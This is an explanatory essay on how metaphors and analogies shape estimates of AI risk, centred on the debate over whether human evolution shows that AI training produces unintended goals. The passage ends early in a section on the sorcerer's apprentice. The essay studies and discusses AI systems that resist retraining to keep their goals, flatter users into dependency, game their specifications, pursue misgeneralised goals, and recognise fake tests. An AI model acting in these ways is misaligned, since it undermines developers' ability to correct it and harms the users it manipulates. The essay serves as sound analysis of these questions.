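# Intuition pumps and metaphors in AI risk arguments, and how they shape judgements about likelihood

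## What intuition pumps and analogies are, and when they count as evidence

Intuition pumps and analogies are ways of thinking about something unfamiliar in terms of something familiar. Both are common in arguments about AI risk, the prospect that advanced artificial intelligence causes harm on a large scale, partly because the systems that worry people most do not exist yet. Some writers compare the arrival of such systems with the evolution of humans, a chess engine beating a grandmaster, corporations that outgrow their founders, or the spread of humans at the expense of other animals. Others compare AI with electricity or a household tool and are less worried. Much of the argument concerns existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and people use the same comparisons to explain the probability they give it, informally called their "P(doom)".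 Some of these comparisons give a reason to change that probability, while others only make an outcome easier to imagine, and telling them apart takes some work.

A metaphor describes one thing as if it were another, as when a programmer calls a neural network a brain. An analogy uses a similarity between two things to explain or predict something about one of them. In a thought experiment, people imagine a situation and consider what would follow from it. A precedent is an actual past case that people treat as a guide to a new one, as judges do with earlier rulings. These terms overlap. Human evolution really happened, so it can serve as a precedent, but it bears on AI only by analogy.

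In 2023, AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* and sorted them by the aspect of AI each one highlights.

| Aspect of AI | Some of the entries | One entry and the concern it raises for policymakers |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | Brain, organism, alien, black box, trick | Alien: incomprehensible and possibly deceptive behaviour |
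| How AI works | Evolutionary process, optimisation process, agent, "stochastic parrot" | Optimisation process: pursuit of the wrong target |
| How people relate to AI | Tool, animal, slave, "mind children" | Animal: who answers for the damage, and whether abuse matters |
| How people use AI | Companion, judge, weapon, "the new electricity" | The new electricity: effects on every industry, and on inequality |
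| What side effects AI has | Pollutant, "algorithmic black swan", usurper of human decisions | Black swan: rare disasters that market forces will not prevent |

Some of the 55 hardly compare AI with anything. "Labour substitute" is a plain description, and "driver of global catastrophic or existential risk" is a forecast. Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025) points to newer taxonomies, including one of eight ways in which people describe AI as if it were human. Maas is interested in law and policy, where the choice of comparison can decide a case. Under American law, a company may escape liability for its chatbot's false statements if a court likens the chatbot to a search engine, but it may be liable if the court decides that the chatbot creates its own content. Maas holds that, for purposes like these, a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable. That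 seems right for choosing a regulatory frame but wrong for estimating a probability, because someone who argues that AI resembles X and will therefore probably do what X did is making a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

### Dennett's term and his test

Maas also says that analogies for AI often make fertile intuition pumps. The term originated in a dispute about whether computers can understand language.

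In 1980 the philosopher John Searle asked readers to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man follows the instructions for handling the shapes and passes out symbols that happen to be correct answers. Searle argued that the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program but still understands no Chinese, so running a program cannot by itself produce understanding (*The Chinese Room Argument*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed Searle's article with 27 commentaries.

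The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied in the same volume with *The Milk of Human Intentionality* (1980), where he accused Searle of having built an "intuition pump", a device that provokes intuitions by working variations on a basic thought experiment. He called such a device "a persuader or pedagogical tool" and said it is not typically a means of discovery, but helps someone who has already found the truth to convince others (*The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* reproduces the passage). Dennett said he loved to use intuition pumps himself, and faulted Searle for drawing favourable intuitions from a misleading story.

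The term was partly an insult from the start, and Dennett's later accounts of it don't quite agree. In remarks published in *Intuition Pumps* (Brockman, 1996), he called his first use of the term "derogatory" and said of the devices, "They're not arguments, they're stories." He also credited them with most of what lasts in philosophy, including Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon, though he thought no philosopher would defend either as a sound argument. In a 2013 book with intuition pumps in its title, he protested that readers had wrongly taken the term as dismissive. He now counted the devices among the tools for thinking. A well-made pump may produce a reliable intuition that prevents a tempting mistake. If the intuition still looks doubtful, the pump is useful because it directs attention to whatever is wrong with its own assumptions.

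Dennett took his test for telling a good intuition pump from a bad one from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, with whom he edited *The Mind's I* in 1981. The test is to "turn all the knobs", which means changing the story's details one at a time to see whether the intuition survives. For the Chinese room, they listed five knobs: the material the system is made of, the accuracy with which it reproduces the computation, its size, the kind of being inside, and the speed at which that being works. Dennett later turned another, the level of description. Understanding seems absent when we focus on the man shuffling symbols, but its absence is much less obvious when we consider the whole system and how much a program would need to contain to hold a conversation. In 1984 the philosopher David Cole reversed the story by imagining that each of his own neurons was conscious. Cole understands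 English, but none of these neurons would, and each would find it implausible that all of them together did.

Small details of wording can greatly affect how persuasive a thought experiment is. Searle had written of "bits of paper", and Hofstadter complained that the phrase led readers to underestimate the size of the necessary program by many orders of magnitude. But Hofstadter misquoted the phrase as "a few slips", and Searle objected in the *New York Review of Books* that this misrepresented the whole argument. Dennett was delighted, because if so small a change could make or break the thought experiment, readers deserved to know that before considering it.

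The test identifies the source of an intuition. Dennett and Hofstadter advise distrusting an intuition when a simplification produces it, rather than just removing distracting detail. Passing the test is weaker evidence for an intuition than failing is against it. For example, the intuition that heavy objects fall faster than light ones survives many changes of object and height, but it is false in a vacuum. For intuitions that pass, Dennett had further checks, such as asking whether an equally robust story produces the opposite intuition and whether the intuition leads to any new prediction. He also offered a rule of thumb that a thought experiment loses value the further it departs from reality. He aimed this rule at stories that break the laws of nature, such as a cow giving birth to a shark. A machine that outthinks people breaks no known law, so the rule does not discredit most stories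 about superintelligent machines.

### The structure of an analogical argument

An intuition pump can work without any stated inference. An analogical argument is an inference, and one can write it down. Call the familiar case the source, $S$, and the case in question the target, $T$:

1. $S$ and $T$ share certain known features, $P$.
2. $S$ also has a further feature, $Q$.
3. So $T$ has $Q$ as well, or something like it.

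The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) illustrates argument by analogy with Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets. Earth and Mars both orbit the sun, turn on an axis and have at least one moon. Earth has life, so Reid concluded that it was "not unreasonable to think" that other planets have it too. Any theory of analogy has to explain why this argument is weak even though its premises are true.

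Counting similarities does not show how strong an analogy is. John Stuart Mill suggested that if two things agree in nine known properties out of ten, the probability that they agree in some further property is 0.9. But there is no natural way to count properties, and the ones listed are never a random sample, because people choose similarities to support an analogy and differences to oppose it. Some similarities are also irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noticed that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical structure as "is congruent with", among line segments, but this gives no reason to think that line segments behave like swans.

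In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse distinguished two kinds of relation in an analogy. Horizontal relations are resemblances between the source and the target, such as Earth and Mars both having moons. Vertical relations hold between features within one domain, such as having a moon and supporting life. Hesse required the vertical relations to be causal. The shared features must help produce the inferred feature in the source, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target. Reid's argument fails this test because he had no account of how moons or rotation help produce life, so finding them on Mars gave him very little reason to think it was inhabited.

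Hesse's condition is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including colour, crooked motion and a sulphurous smell. He predicted that lightning too would be drawn to metal points, although he knew of no causal link between that property and the other twelve. A strong correlation was enough to justify running the experiment. Paul Bartha's 2010 account therefore loosens Hesse's condition and sets two requirements. The first, which he calls prior association, is a clear connection in the source, causal or otherwise, between the shared features and the projected one. The second, which he calls potential for generalisation, is that there is reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, meaning that no known difference would break it.

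A difference that bears on the conclusion in this way is a disanalogy, and the law has a clear example. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill from ginger beer with a dead snail in the bottle. One ground was that the customer had no chance to inspect the contents. A later court extended the ruling to engineers whose careless repair brought down a lift. Another court refused to extend it to a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew of its faults. Although lifts and cranes are far more like each other than either is like ginger beer, only the opportunity to inspect determined whether the ruling applied.

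Shared features can also count against a conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, and the planetary scientist Christopher McKay used this to argue that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was in ancient times, so it resembles Antarctica more closely today. But cold hinders life, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars, even though the resemblance is weaker.

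The philosopher John Norton argues that every good analogy rests on particular facts about its subject and that there is no universal rule of analogical inference. Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal schema, so each AI analogy has to be examined separately. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives a simple example: governments regulate cigarettes, which do more harm than good, so they should also regulate AI, which might do the same. Whether this argument works depends on what justifies regulating cigarettes. If the justification is net harm to the public, the argument needs evidence that AI does net harm, which facts about cigarettes can't provide. If the justification is that users become addicted, the argument applies to some AI products but not others.

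### Explaining, picturing and supplying a case

The same *Analogy Bank* refers readers to an essay by Matthew Barnett on how analogies mislead. By 2024, Barnett had grown tired of most of the comparisons in circulation. He had collected ten, several from prominent people. One, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, was about inviting a superior alien species to come and be our slaves, and another, by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was about nuclear weapons. Barnett objected that such comparisons make listeners feel they have a model of how AI will behave when nobody has given them one.

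Barnett distinguishes three uses of an analogy: explaining a new concept, evoking a picture, and supplying one member of a class of past cases, from which a person could work out how often some outcome occurs or build a model of it. He accepts the first two as aids to communication but not as arguments. He considers the third a weak argument until somebody searches out all the relevant cases without favouring those that suit the desired conclusion.

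Across these uses, showing that an outcome is possible differs from showing that it is plausible. Misalignment, for example, is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend. One example of a tame animal that turned on its owner is enough to show that a system could behave well in training and badly afterwards, and it hardly matters how the speaker found the example. To show that this outcome is plausible, the speaker needs a reason to choose that animal over a gentler one; Barnett asks why a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. Changing the species is another way of turning Hofstadter's knob. If the sense of danger disappears when the species changes, the choice of species was producing it, and the speaker still has to explain which animal AI resembles in the respects that matter.

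Barnett uses "plausible" to mean something close to "reasonably likely". Philosophers of analogy often use the word more modestly, for a hypothesis that deserves further investigation, and they warn against converting that status into a number. Darwin seems to have meant the modest sense when he wrote that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree". A decent analogy can therefore show that a hypothesis is more than merely possible without showing that it is likely.

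is about the right opening for a conclusion on that rung; "I expect" claims too much.

The main reply to Barnett is that nobody can reason about a technology that does not exist yet without comparing it to something. In Barnett's own picture of the future, AI systems are trained on human data and gradually integrated into human society under growing oversight. His essay presents this as a simple extension of current trends. One reader objected that this is also an analogy, since it compares future systems with present ones, but that its premises are unstated. An explicit analogy at least lets everyone see the argument. Another reader proposed pairing each analogy with a competing one and saying where between the two AI probably falls.

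The reply works against anyone who rejects all comparisons, but it does less to support the chimpanzee analogy. Present AI systems are built by the same method as the systems people expect next, and researchers can run experiments to find out which features of the training produce which behaviour. That link between training and behaviour is the prior association Bartha asks for. The comparison between present and future systems can still fail if more capable systems differ in some important way, but the two sides can say what that difference would be and look for it.

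### Reference classes, base rates and likelihood ratios

Barnett's third use relies on three terms from probability, as does any attempt to put a number on a comparison. An example about a late train, with invented figures, is enough to explain them.

A commuter wants to know how likely the 8:10 train is to run late tomorrow. She looks at the past year's 250 weekday services. These are her reference class, the set of past cases she groups tomorrow's train with. Fifty of them ran late, so the base rate, the frequency of the outcome within the class, is 20%. But tomorrow is a winter morning, and 24 of the 60 winter services ran late, which is 40%. Both figures are correct, but switching to the winter class doubles her estimate, and she can't determine which class to use by arithmetic alone.

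The next morning, five minutes before departure, the board shows no platform number. She knows from experience that this happens on 60% of the days when the train is late and 15% of the days when it is on time. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 15%, which is 4. A blank board is four times as probable when the train is late as when it is on time, so it should raise her estimate that the train is late. If the number were missing equally often on both kinds of day, the ratio would be 1, and the blank board should not change her estimate, however ominous it looked.

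A comparison can be evidence about the probability of an AI catastrophe in two ways. It can be a case in a reference class, such as one species displacing another, provided that someone has also counted the cases that went differently. Or it can report an observation that is more probable if AI is dangerous than if it is safe. A story that would sound equally gripping whether AI is dangerous or safe has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change the probability estimate.

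Evidence normally changes a probability because it is new, but the facts in even a good analogy are usually old. Everyone in the debate already knows that humans evolved and that gorillas are endangered. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a person who has already taken a fact into account cannot raise a probability by taking it into account again. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that anyone who follows a rule for raising their confidence without new evidence will accept as fair a set of bets that is certain to lose them money.

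Philosophers have suggested ways round this. An analogy may help someone set the starting probability of a hypothesis that nobody had considered before, though a person can do this only once. It may also help someone see that facts they already knew bear on a question they had kept separate. Archaeologists reinterpret old finds in this way, and AI researchers seem to do the same when they first think hard about evolution. The revision can be reasonable, but no rule fixes its size, so two careful people may hear the same analogy and change their estimates by very different amounts.

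A more ambitious proposal is to experiment on the source of the analogy. Physicists cannot test whether black holes emit the radiation that Stephen Hawking predicted, but they can build laboratory systems that obey similar equations and look for the equivalent effect. Radin Dardashti and colleagues argued in 2017 that a positive result would be evidence about black holes themselves. Karen Crowther and colleagues answered that nobody knows whether the equations describe real black holes, and that without that link the result is evidence only about the laboratory system. Drug trials on animals provide stronger evidence about people, because biologists know of many relevant similarities between the two. Experiments on today's AI systems probably fall somewhere between the black hole experiments and the animal trials. They produce new observations, whereas the analogies with evolution and gorillas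 offer none to anyone who already knows the facts. Their weight as evidence depends on how much of what produces the behaviour carries over to later systems.

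## Human evolution as a precedent for AI with unintended goals

People who compare AI training with human evolution want to show that a process can select for one thing and produce minds that want another. In the usual telling, evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting copies carried by relatives. The argument runs as follows:

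1. Natural selection shaped humans by favouring whatever raised their inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans came to want other things, such as sweet food and sex, and they pursue these even when it adds nothing to their fitness, as with calorie-free sweeteners and contraception.
3. AI training also selects on outcomes. It keeps whatever scores well, and nobody specifies what goes on inside the system.
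4. So a trained AI will want things that its developers did not choose.

The conclusion that AI "will" have unintended goals could mean either that this can happen or that it probably will. One clear example is enough to support the first claim, as with the tame animal that turned on its owner. For the second, human evolution has to resemble AI training in whatever led humans to want things other than reproductive fitness, and even then it is a single case.

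### From learned optimisation to sucralose

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described the underlying problem in 2019 in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which *IABIED Book Review* summarises. Developers choose a numerical measure of success, called the outer objective. A procedure called gradient descent then makes many small changes to the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its score. If the network ends up pursuing a goal of its own, that goal is called its inner objective. Gradient descent responds only to behaviour, so any goal that produces the right behaviour during training scores as well as the intended one.

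The 2019 paper gives two reasons why training might produce the wrong goal. Several goals often fit the training data equally well, and training may favour simple goals over complicated ones. Humans ended up with the goals of avoiding pain and hunger, which are much simpler than maximising one's inclusive genetic fitness.

In 2022, Nate Soares, now president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drew a second lesson from evolution, which he called the "sharp left turn". Evolution built human brains slowly, and those brains then gained abilities far faster than evolution could have added them. Soares expected an AI system's abilities to extend to many new areas in a similarly sudden way, while the methods that had kept its goals as intended stopped working.

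Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, brought the argument to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (the "IABIED" of the review's title). In one of its parables, two aliens try to predict what humans will want. One reasons that natural selection rewards survival and reproduction, so humans will eat only nourishing food and have sex only to produce children. The other correctly expects them to have various drives that merely correlated with reproduction. Humans eventually learned what genetic fitness was but kept using contraception and eating sucralose, a sweetener with no calories. Their ancestors never encountered sucralose, so nothing in their evolution distinguished a taste for sweetness from a taste for energy.

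The book then imagines Mink, a chatbot whose owners train it to delight and retain paying customers, and asks, "What is the 'zero calorie' version of delighted users?" Mink's favourite conversations might turn out to be gibberish that no user ever typed. Once powerful enough, Mink would replace humanity with puppets that produce the gibberish. The book argues that nobody could have predicted this from Mink's training, just as nobody could have predicted sucralose by studying early humans.

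### Whether evolution trained humans and then released them

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that human abilities took off for a reason that AI development doesn't share. In most animals, what an individual learns dies with it, and only genetic changes pass to the next generation. Humans also pass on what they learn through culture. Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution takes a single step. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives in culture, culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

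AI training has no such store of wasted learning that could suddenly be put to use. To repeat what happened to humans, a developer would have to build a learner whose objective made no mention of human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the process that designed it, and leave it unsupervised. Pope compares this to a car company, run by insane space clowns, that fits landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other manufacturers learn nothing about fuel tanks from the explosions. He thinks AI abilities could still rise rapidly if AI systems do AI research or seek out their own training data, but he expects that rise to be less abrupt than the human one and easier to study beforehand.

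Pope concludes that once we understand the mechanism in the human case and see that AI lacks it, we should stop citing evolution altogether when forecasting AI. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this quite a leap, because the same standard would rule out almost every argument from a reference class. That seems too harsh, since Pope's standard is close to Bartha's requirement that no known difference should break the connection an analogy relies on. But Pope has explained only why human abilities rose so quickly, and we need a separate explanation for why humans want sweetness and not fitness.

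The sucralose example treats humans as a system that evolution trained in the ancestral environment and then released into the modern one. Pope points out that nobody alive today learned anything in the ancestral environment. Each brain trains throughout its life on reward signals and its own prediction errors, so an ancient forager and a modern office worker are two training runs of the same design on different data. Differences in their behaviour are not evidence about what one trained system will do when its surroundings change.

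Pope is probably right about most of what people value, but sweetness is a harder case for him. A fifty-year-old who tastes sucralose for the first time will like it immediately, without any new training. Pope could answer that a liking for sweetness is part of the reward system that trains the brain, not a goal the brain learned. Sucralose would then illustrate a badly chosen reward. Developers can also choose rewards badly, so the example would still have some relevance to AI, but as a case of specification gaming, where a system satisfies the literal measure of success and defeats its purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares are more worried about a system that learns the wrong goal from a good reward.

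### Learning within a lifetime

If every brain is a separate training run, training a neural network is more like one person's learning than like evolution. Evolution changes only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and none of what a person learns. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly, much as learning changes the connections between neurons. Several critics quoted in *IABIED Book Review* conclude that evolution had only coarse control over what people came to want, and that developers have much finer control.

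*The Evolution Argument Sucks* takes the point further, arguing that probably no genome could specify a creature that reliably grows up wanting something as abstract as genetic fitness, whatever its surroundings. If so, evolution failed at an impossible task, which is very weak evidence that developers will fail at the easier task of training the "brain" itself. It would be better evidence that developers would fail if they tried to instil values by choosing a network's architecture and then left the network to learn unsupervised, but nobody is trying to do that.

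Another of the quoted critics argues that AI development has no real counterpart to evolution's search. A project that copied evolution would automatically try out many learning algorithms and train a fresh model with each. In practice, engineers invent the algorithms themselves, because the algorithms are often simple enough for people to design and training a large model for every candidate would cost far too much.

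The reviewer replies that one common training method does have two levels. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use it to train the chatbot. The reward model corresponds to the drives that evolution supplied, and the chatbot's training corresponds to a lifetime of learning. The resemblance is only rough, however. Developers fit the reward model to judgements about the behaviour they care about, and they can replace it within the same project if it turns out badly, whereas evolution could only correct human drives through births and deaths over many generations.

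The lifetime comparison doesn't clearly favour the optimists either. Many people refuse to try heroin even though they know it would be pleasant, because they have learned to care more about their health or their families than about the reward. This shows that a learner can acquire lasting goals that differ from its training signal. That is welcome in the case of heroin, but a developer who wanted a system to care about exactly what the signal measured would have failed. One commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* called lifetime learning a better comparison than evolution and thought it led to different conclusions, but ranked it below experiments on actual language models.

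### What natural selection selected for

Some critics reject the first premise, that natural selection optimises for fitness. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths ensures that each pale moth leaves three surviving offspring and each dark moth leaves one. The pale moths then have a fitness of 3 and the dark moths a fitness of 1, but the breeder is selecting for paleness, not fitness. The fitness figures measure how strongly she favours pale moths.

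Natural selection works the same way, except that the favoured trait keeps changing. Dark peppered moths became common when soot blackened English cities, because birds found them harder to see, and pale ones recovered when the air cleared. "Optimising for fitness" is then shorthand for selecting a long series of particular traits, so there was never a constant target for humans to miss.

Seen this way, humans still seem to behave much as they evolved to. They still want sex, and they still love and protect their children. People had always limited their families, sometimes by infanticide or neglect, so contraception didn't suddenly break a link between sex and family size. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are an asset. Evolution seems to have produced people who weigh children against other things, and modern people still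 do. On this reading, the human precedent is weak evidence that AI systems will go on pursuing whatever their training selected.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because training may select for something other than what the developers intended. If human raters reward answers that look correct, training selects for answers that look correct, including wrong ones. The objection does show that the first premise should be reworded to say that natural selection favoured traits that led to reproduction in past environments, and that few of those traits were a desire to spread one's genes. The argument still works in this form, but humans no longer seem to be an example of a system that departed from its purpose.

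Writers on AI also sometimes misidentify what evolution supposedly aims for. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects to the claim that people care about friends, family and perhaps passing on their traits, but not about their genes. Fitness concerns the spread of inherited traits, however the body encodes them. An animal could easily pack its cells with spare copies of its DNA, but this would not make it fitter. Someone who wants children who take after them already wants roughly what natural selection favours, even if they have never heard of DNA.

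### How badly humans have failed by evolution's standard

There are now over eight billion people. According to *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, the same drives that supposedly led humans astray led them to build industrial civilisation, and the population grew rapidly as a result. If people had a stronger urge to reproduce, they might have spent less effort on other things that keep children alive, and there might be fewer people today. Birth rates are falling in many countries, but they may not fall for ever, just as it was never certain that the population would grow until the food ran out.

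One commenter rejected the claim about industry as impossible to define, let alone measure. The birth rate is easy to measure, and it is far better than chance but far worse than the optimum. The commenter added that an AI with a similar relationship to its training signal would probably count as misaligned.

The two agree on most of the facts but differ over whether to count the people who exist or the opportunities to reproduce that people turn down. The second count is closer to the worry about AI, which concerns what a system does once it has better options. Still, human genes have spread widely even though people mostly don't care about spreading them, so a mismatch of goals need not end in disaster for the original goal. This may be partly because humans have had no way to produce children without passing on genes, whereas a powerful AI might have many ways to get what it wants without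 people.

Even sucralose can support the opposite conclusion. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that in countries with plenty of food, a taste for sugar leads to obesity, which harms health and fertility. A sweetener without calories therefore corrects for this, moving people back towards reproducing. People also don't want unlimited amounts of it, because they have other desires that compete with it.

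Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with a large mixture of preferences will probably have at least one that it can always satisfy slightly better with more matter and energy, which makes the mixture as a whole insatiable. One reviewer replies that humans have open-ended preferences too. A millionaire would gladly accept another $20 but wouldn't spend the night doing unpleasant work for it. Human evolution provides little support for Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, since the only minds of this kind it has produced have many drives that restrain one another.

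Hofstadter's test of changing one detail at a time is also useful. Suppose the book had used parents' love for their children as its example instead of sucralose. The same selection process produced that love, and it has persisted as people moved from foraging bands to farms and then to cities. The lesson would then seem to be that selection can instil a lasting concern for something close to its target. Both examples are real, but a person who hears only one will get a misleading idea of how often selected goals differ from what they were selected for.

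### Developers can test and correct

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that human evolution had no engineer who could pause it, check its progress, introduce clever tests and make changes. AI companies can do all of this, and they also have to sell useful products and obey the law.

The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar criticism of the book. He accepts evolution as a way to give laypeople the gist of AI training, or to explain that a system may not do what its developers trained it to do in unfamiliar conditions. But he thinks it is a bad guide to how hard alignment is. No one was trying to make evolved creatures maximise their fitness in new environments, whereas developers will be trying to do the equivalent with AI. They can watch a model in many environments, including some designed to expose its faults. They can shape it in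 much finer detail than selection among random genomes allows, and they have limited tools for looking inside it. They can also train away any general desire to replicate or gain power, which natural selection favoured.

These differences make a developer look more like an animal breeder than like natural selection. A breeder who wants gentle dogs can see how each dog behaves with strangers and choose which ones to mate. Defenders of the evolution comparison answer that dogs never gain power over their breeders, whereas a system that began as a chat assistant might one day be able to satisfy its preferences without human approval. That change worries them most, and nobody can realistically test a system in that position. Developers would learn little about how it would use a lot of power by giving it a little, and a capable system may recognise a fake opportunity.

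In a reply to MacAskill, Rob Bensinger of MIRI agrees that developers have many tools that evolution lacked, but considers them very unlikely to be enough if companies race to build superintelligence. He also denies that the book's main case rests on the analogy. In his view, evolution illustrates the specific point that the link between what a process selects for and what the resulting mind eventually wants is complicated by default.

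Bensinger then restates the argument without mentioning evolution. Training for success tends to produce minds with many internal drives whose combined effect happens to be success in training. Current systems show signs of such drives, some of them very strange. Developers' corrections seem to suppress the symptoms without removing the causes, so a model that behaves well in English may misbehave when a user switches to Portuguese.

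Another defender thought that MacAskill had removed steps the book's argument depends on. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that developers will struggle to find some of the complications and to fix others. Some may appear only after an AI has reflected at length on its own goals or built further AIs. They write that their warning would be "if any fool builds it, everyone dies" if every problem appeared early and was easy to solve.

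This defence answers the charge that the book relies on one analogy, but it also reduces what the analogy contributes. The disputed claims are now that corrections don't reach the causes of faults and that some faults stay hidden until it is too late. Evolution is not evidence for either claim, because nobody was looking for faults in early humans or trying to correct them.

MacAskill's list also has a weakness, because developers can correct a system only while it lets them. Most people would refuse a treatment that made them care only about their genetic fitness, because they would then do less for everything they care about now. *IABIED Book Review* uses this example to explain why an AI that already had the wrong goal would have a reason to avoid retraining. The human example does help here, because it shows how a mind with unintended goals might regard an attempt to correct them.

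### From possible to likely

Almost none of these objections affects the weak reading of the conclusion. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that when a process selects on some criterion and produces a thing with goals, those goals may differ from the criterion, but it holds that evolution supports little more than this. Only Pope's point about separate training runs seriously threatens the use of evolution as a proof of possibility. If he is right, humans are not an example of a trained system whose goals go wrong in new conditions, and showing that this particular failure is possible requires a different example. The claim that fitness was never a target also weakens the proof somewhat, because it removes the clear contrast between evolution's target and its result.

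The other objections give reasons to expect unintended goals to be rarer in AI than the human case suggests, because the network can be controlled more finely, tested and corrected. The size of the human population is relevant to how much harm such goals do. None of these objections provides a numerical estimate. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. MacAskill has given a range of 1–10% for existential risk from AI, depending on the definition. Both men know the facts of human evolution and accept that AI systems could acquire unintended goals, so something else must account for most of the difference between their estimates.

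Part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case is a counting argument. They argue that human values occupy a tiny part of the space of possible goals, so an imprecise process will almost certainly miss them. Critics quoted in *IABIED Book Review* reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Many more networks fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both, but large networks routinely succeed because gradient descent doesn't choose among them at random. A count of possible goals therefore can't be turned into a probability without knowing how likely training is to produce each one. We can't get those likelihoods from evolution, because it shaped minds through a different process.

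It is also doubtful that the resemblance between training and evolution led Yudkowsky to his conclusion. The book emphasizes that companies grow AI systems and don't design them line by line. But Collier points out in her 2025 review, *More Was Possible*, that he had already concluded in 2006 that AI would have alien values, when he expected programmers to build it by hand. His reason then was different. He thought the system's values would change suddenly as it improved itself. The newer argument could still be right. But if someone would have reached the same conclusion however engineers built AI, learning that they grow it should not have raised that person's confidence much.

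### Tests on AI systems

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that evolution may have been worth using as evidence about AI in 2005, when nobody had anything better, but that it no longer is. Researchers can now train AI systems and see how they behave in unfamiliar conditions. The paper draws a comparison with war casualties. The fact that most wars cause fewer than a million casualties is a reasonable starting point for guessing how bad the next war will be, but a silly way to estimate the casualties of the war in Ukraine, about which there is direct evidence.

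The 2025 book could have used more of this evidence. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* complains that the book's central claim needed examples of this kind of misalignment having already occurred. It seems more natural to the reviewer to assume that a system trained to do something will prefer to do it.

*IABIED Book Review* recounts a good example of an AI learning an unintended goal. In 2022, researchers trained an agent on a video game called CoinRun and rewarded it for collecting a coin, which they always placed at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random positions, the agent still went to the end of the level and rarely got the coin. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training. While the coin stayed at the end, going to the coin, going to the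 end and going to something round and yellow all earned the same reward, so training did not favour any one of these goals over the others.

CoinRun is a better proof of possibility than evolution. The agent is a single system that researchers trained and then placed in new conditions, so Pope's objection to the human case doesn't apply. There is also no dispute about the target, because the researchers wrote the reward.

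CoinRun isn't much use for estimating how often training produces unintended goals, because its training levels gave the agent no way to tell the goals apart. The problem was also easy to fix by varying the coin's position during training. Evolution couldn't make the equivalent change of exposing early humans to sucralose. An AI developer can make such changes, but has to know which possible goals to separate. That is obvious in CoinRun, but the Mink story was designed so that nobody would think of testing for Mink's strange tastes. Further study of human evolution won't show whether real AI systems are more like CoinRun or more like Mink.

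Language models learn from human writing, and Collier argues that their failures have so far looked human. "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, flew into a jealous rage after failing to break up a journalist's marriage. Chatbots that flatter users into dependency do so for an equally familiar reason, since flattery keeps people using the product. Evolution differs because it had no ready-made values to copy. This difference makes Mink's taste for gibberish look less typical of the unintended goals to expect from AI, but it is only partly reassuring, because human motives also include ambition and revenge.

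Collier also wrote in September 2025 that overt hostility like Sydney's had become extremely rare in ChatGPT, which then had 700 million weekly users. This counts against any claim that training never works. But most of those users were having ordinary conversations, which give a model few chances to act on an unintended goal. Collier agrees that methods that worked on a relatively small model from 2023 may not work on more capable and autonomous ones.

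Other optimists rely on what models understand. *AI is easy to control*, an essay quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, observed that the moral judgements of models such as GPT-4 already largely agreed with common sense. It concluded that an AI would understand human values well before it became dangerous. That may be right, but a system can understand a goal without adopting it, as the human precedent shows. Biologists understand genetic fitness well, and they use contraception too. To find out whether a model pursues a goal it understands, researchers have to put it in situations where pursuing that goal and pursuing a different one would lead to different behaviour, as they did when they moved the coin.

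## Genies, King Midas and the paperclip maximiser

In many old stories, a powerful servant carries out a badly stated wish and ruins the person who made it. Writers on AI risk use these stories to argue that a machine could do great harm by doing exactly what it was told. The argument from evolution concerns systems that learn the wrong goal in training, whereas the servant in a wish story pursues the goal its master gave it, and that goal is mistaken.

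### From the sorcerer's apprentice to paperclips

In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away, and has nearly drowned by the time the master returns. The mathematician Norbert Wiener applied the fable to computers in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), where his main concern was speed. If the boy had needed to look up the spell for stopping the broom, he might have drowned before he found it. Similarly, people may be able to switch off a fast machine but learn too late that they should. Wiener compared them to patients with a nerve disease who can't stand up, despite healthy muscles, because they can't feel where their limbs are.

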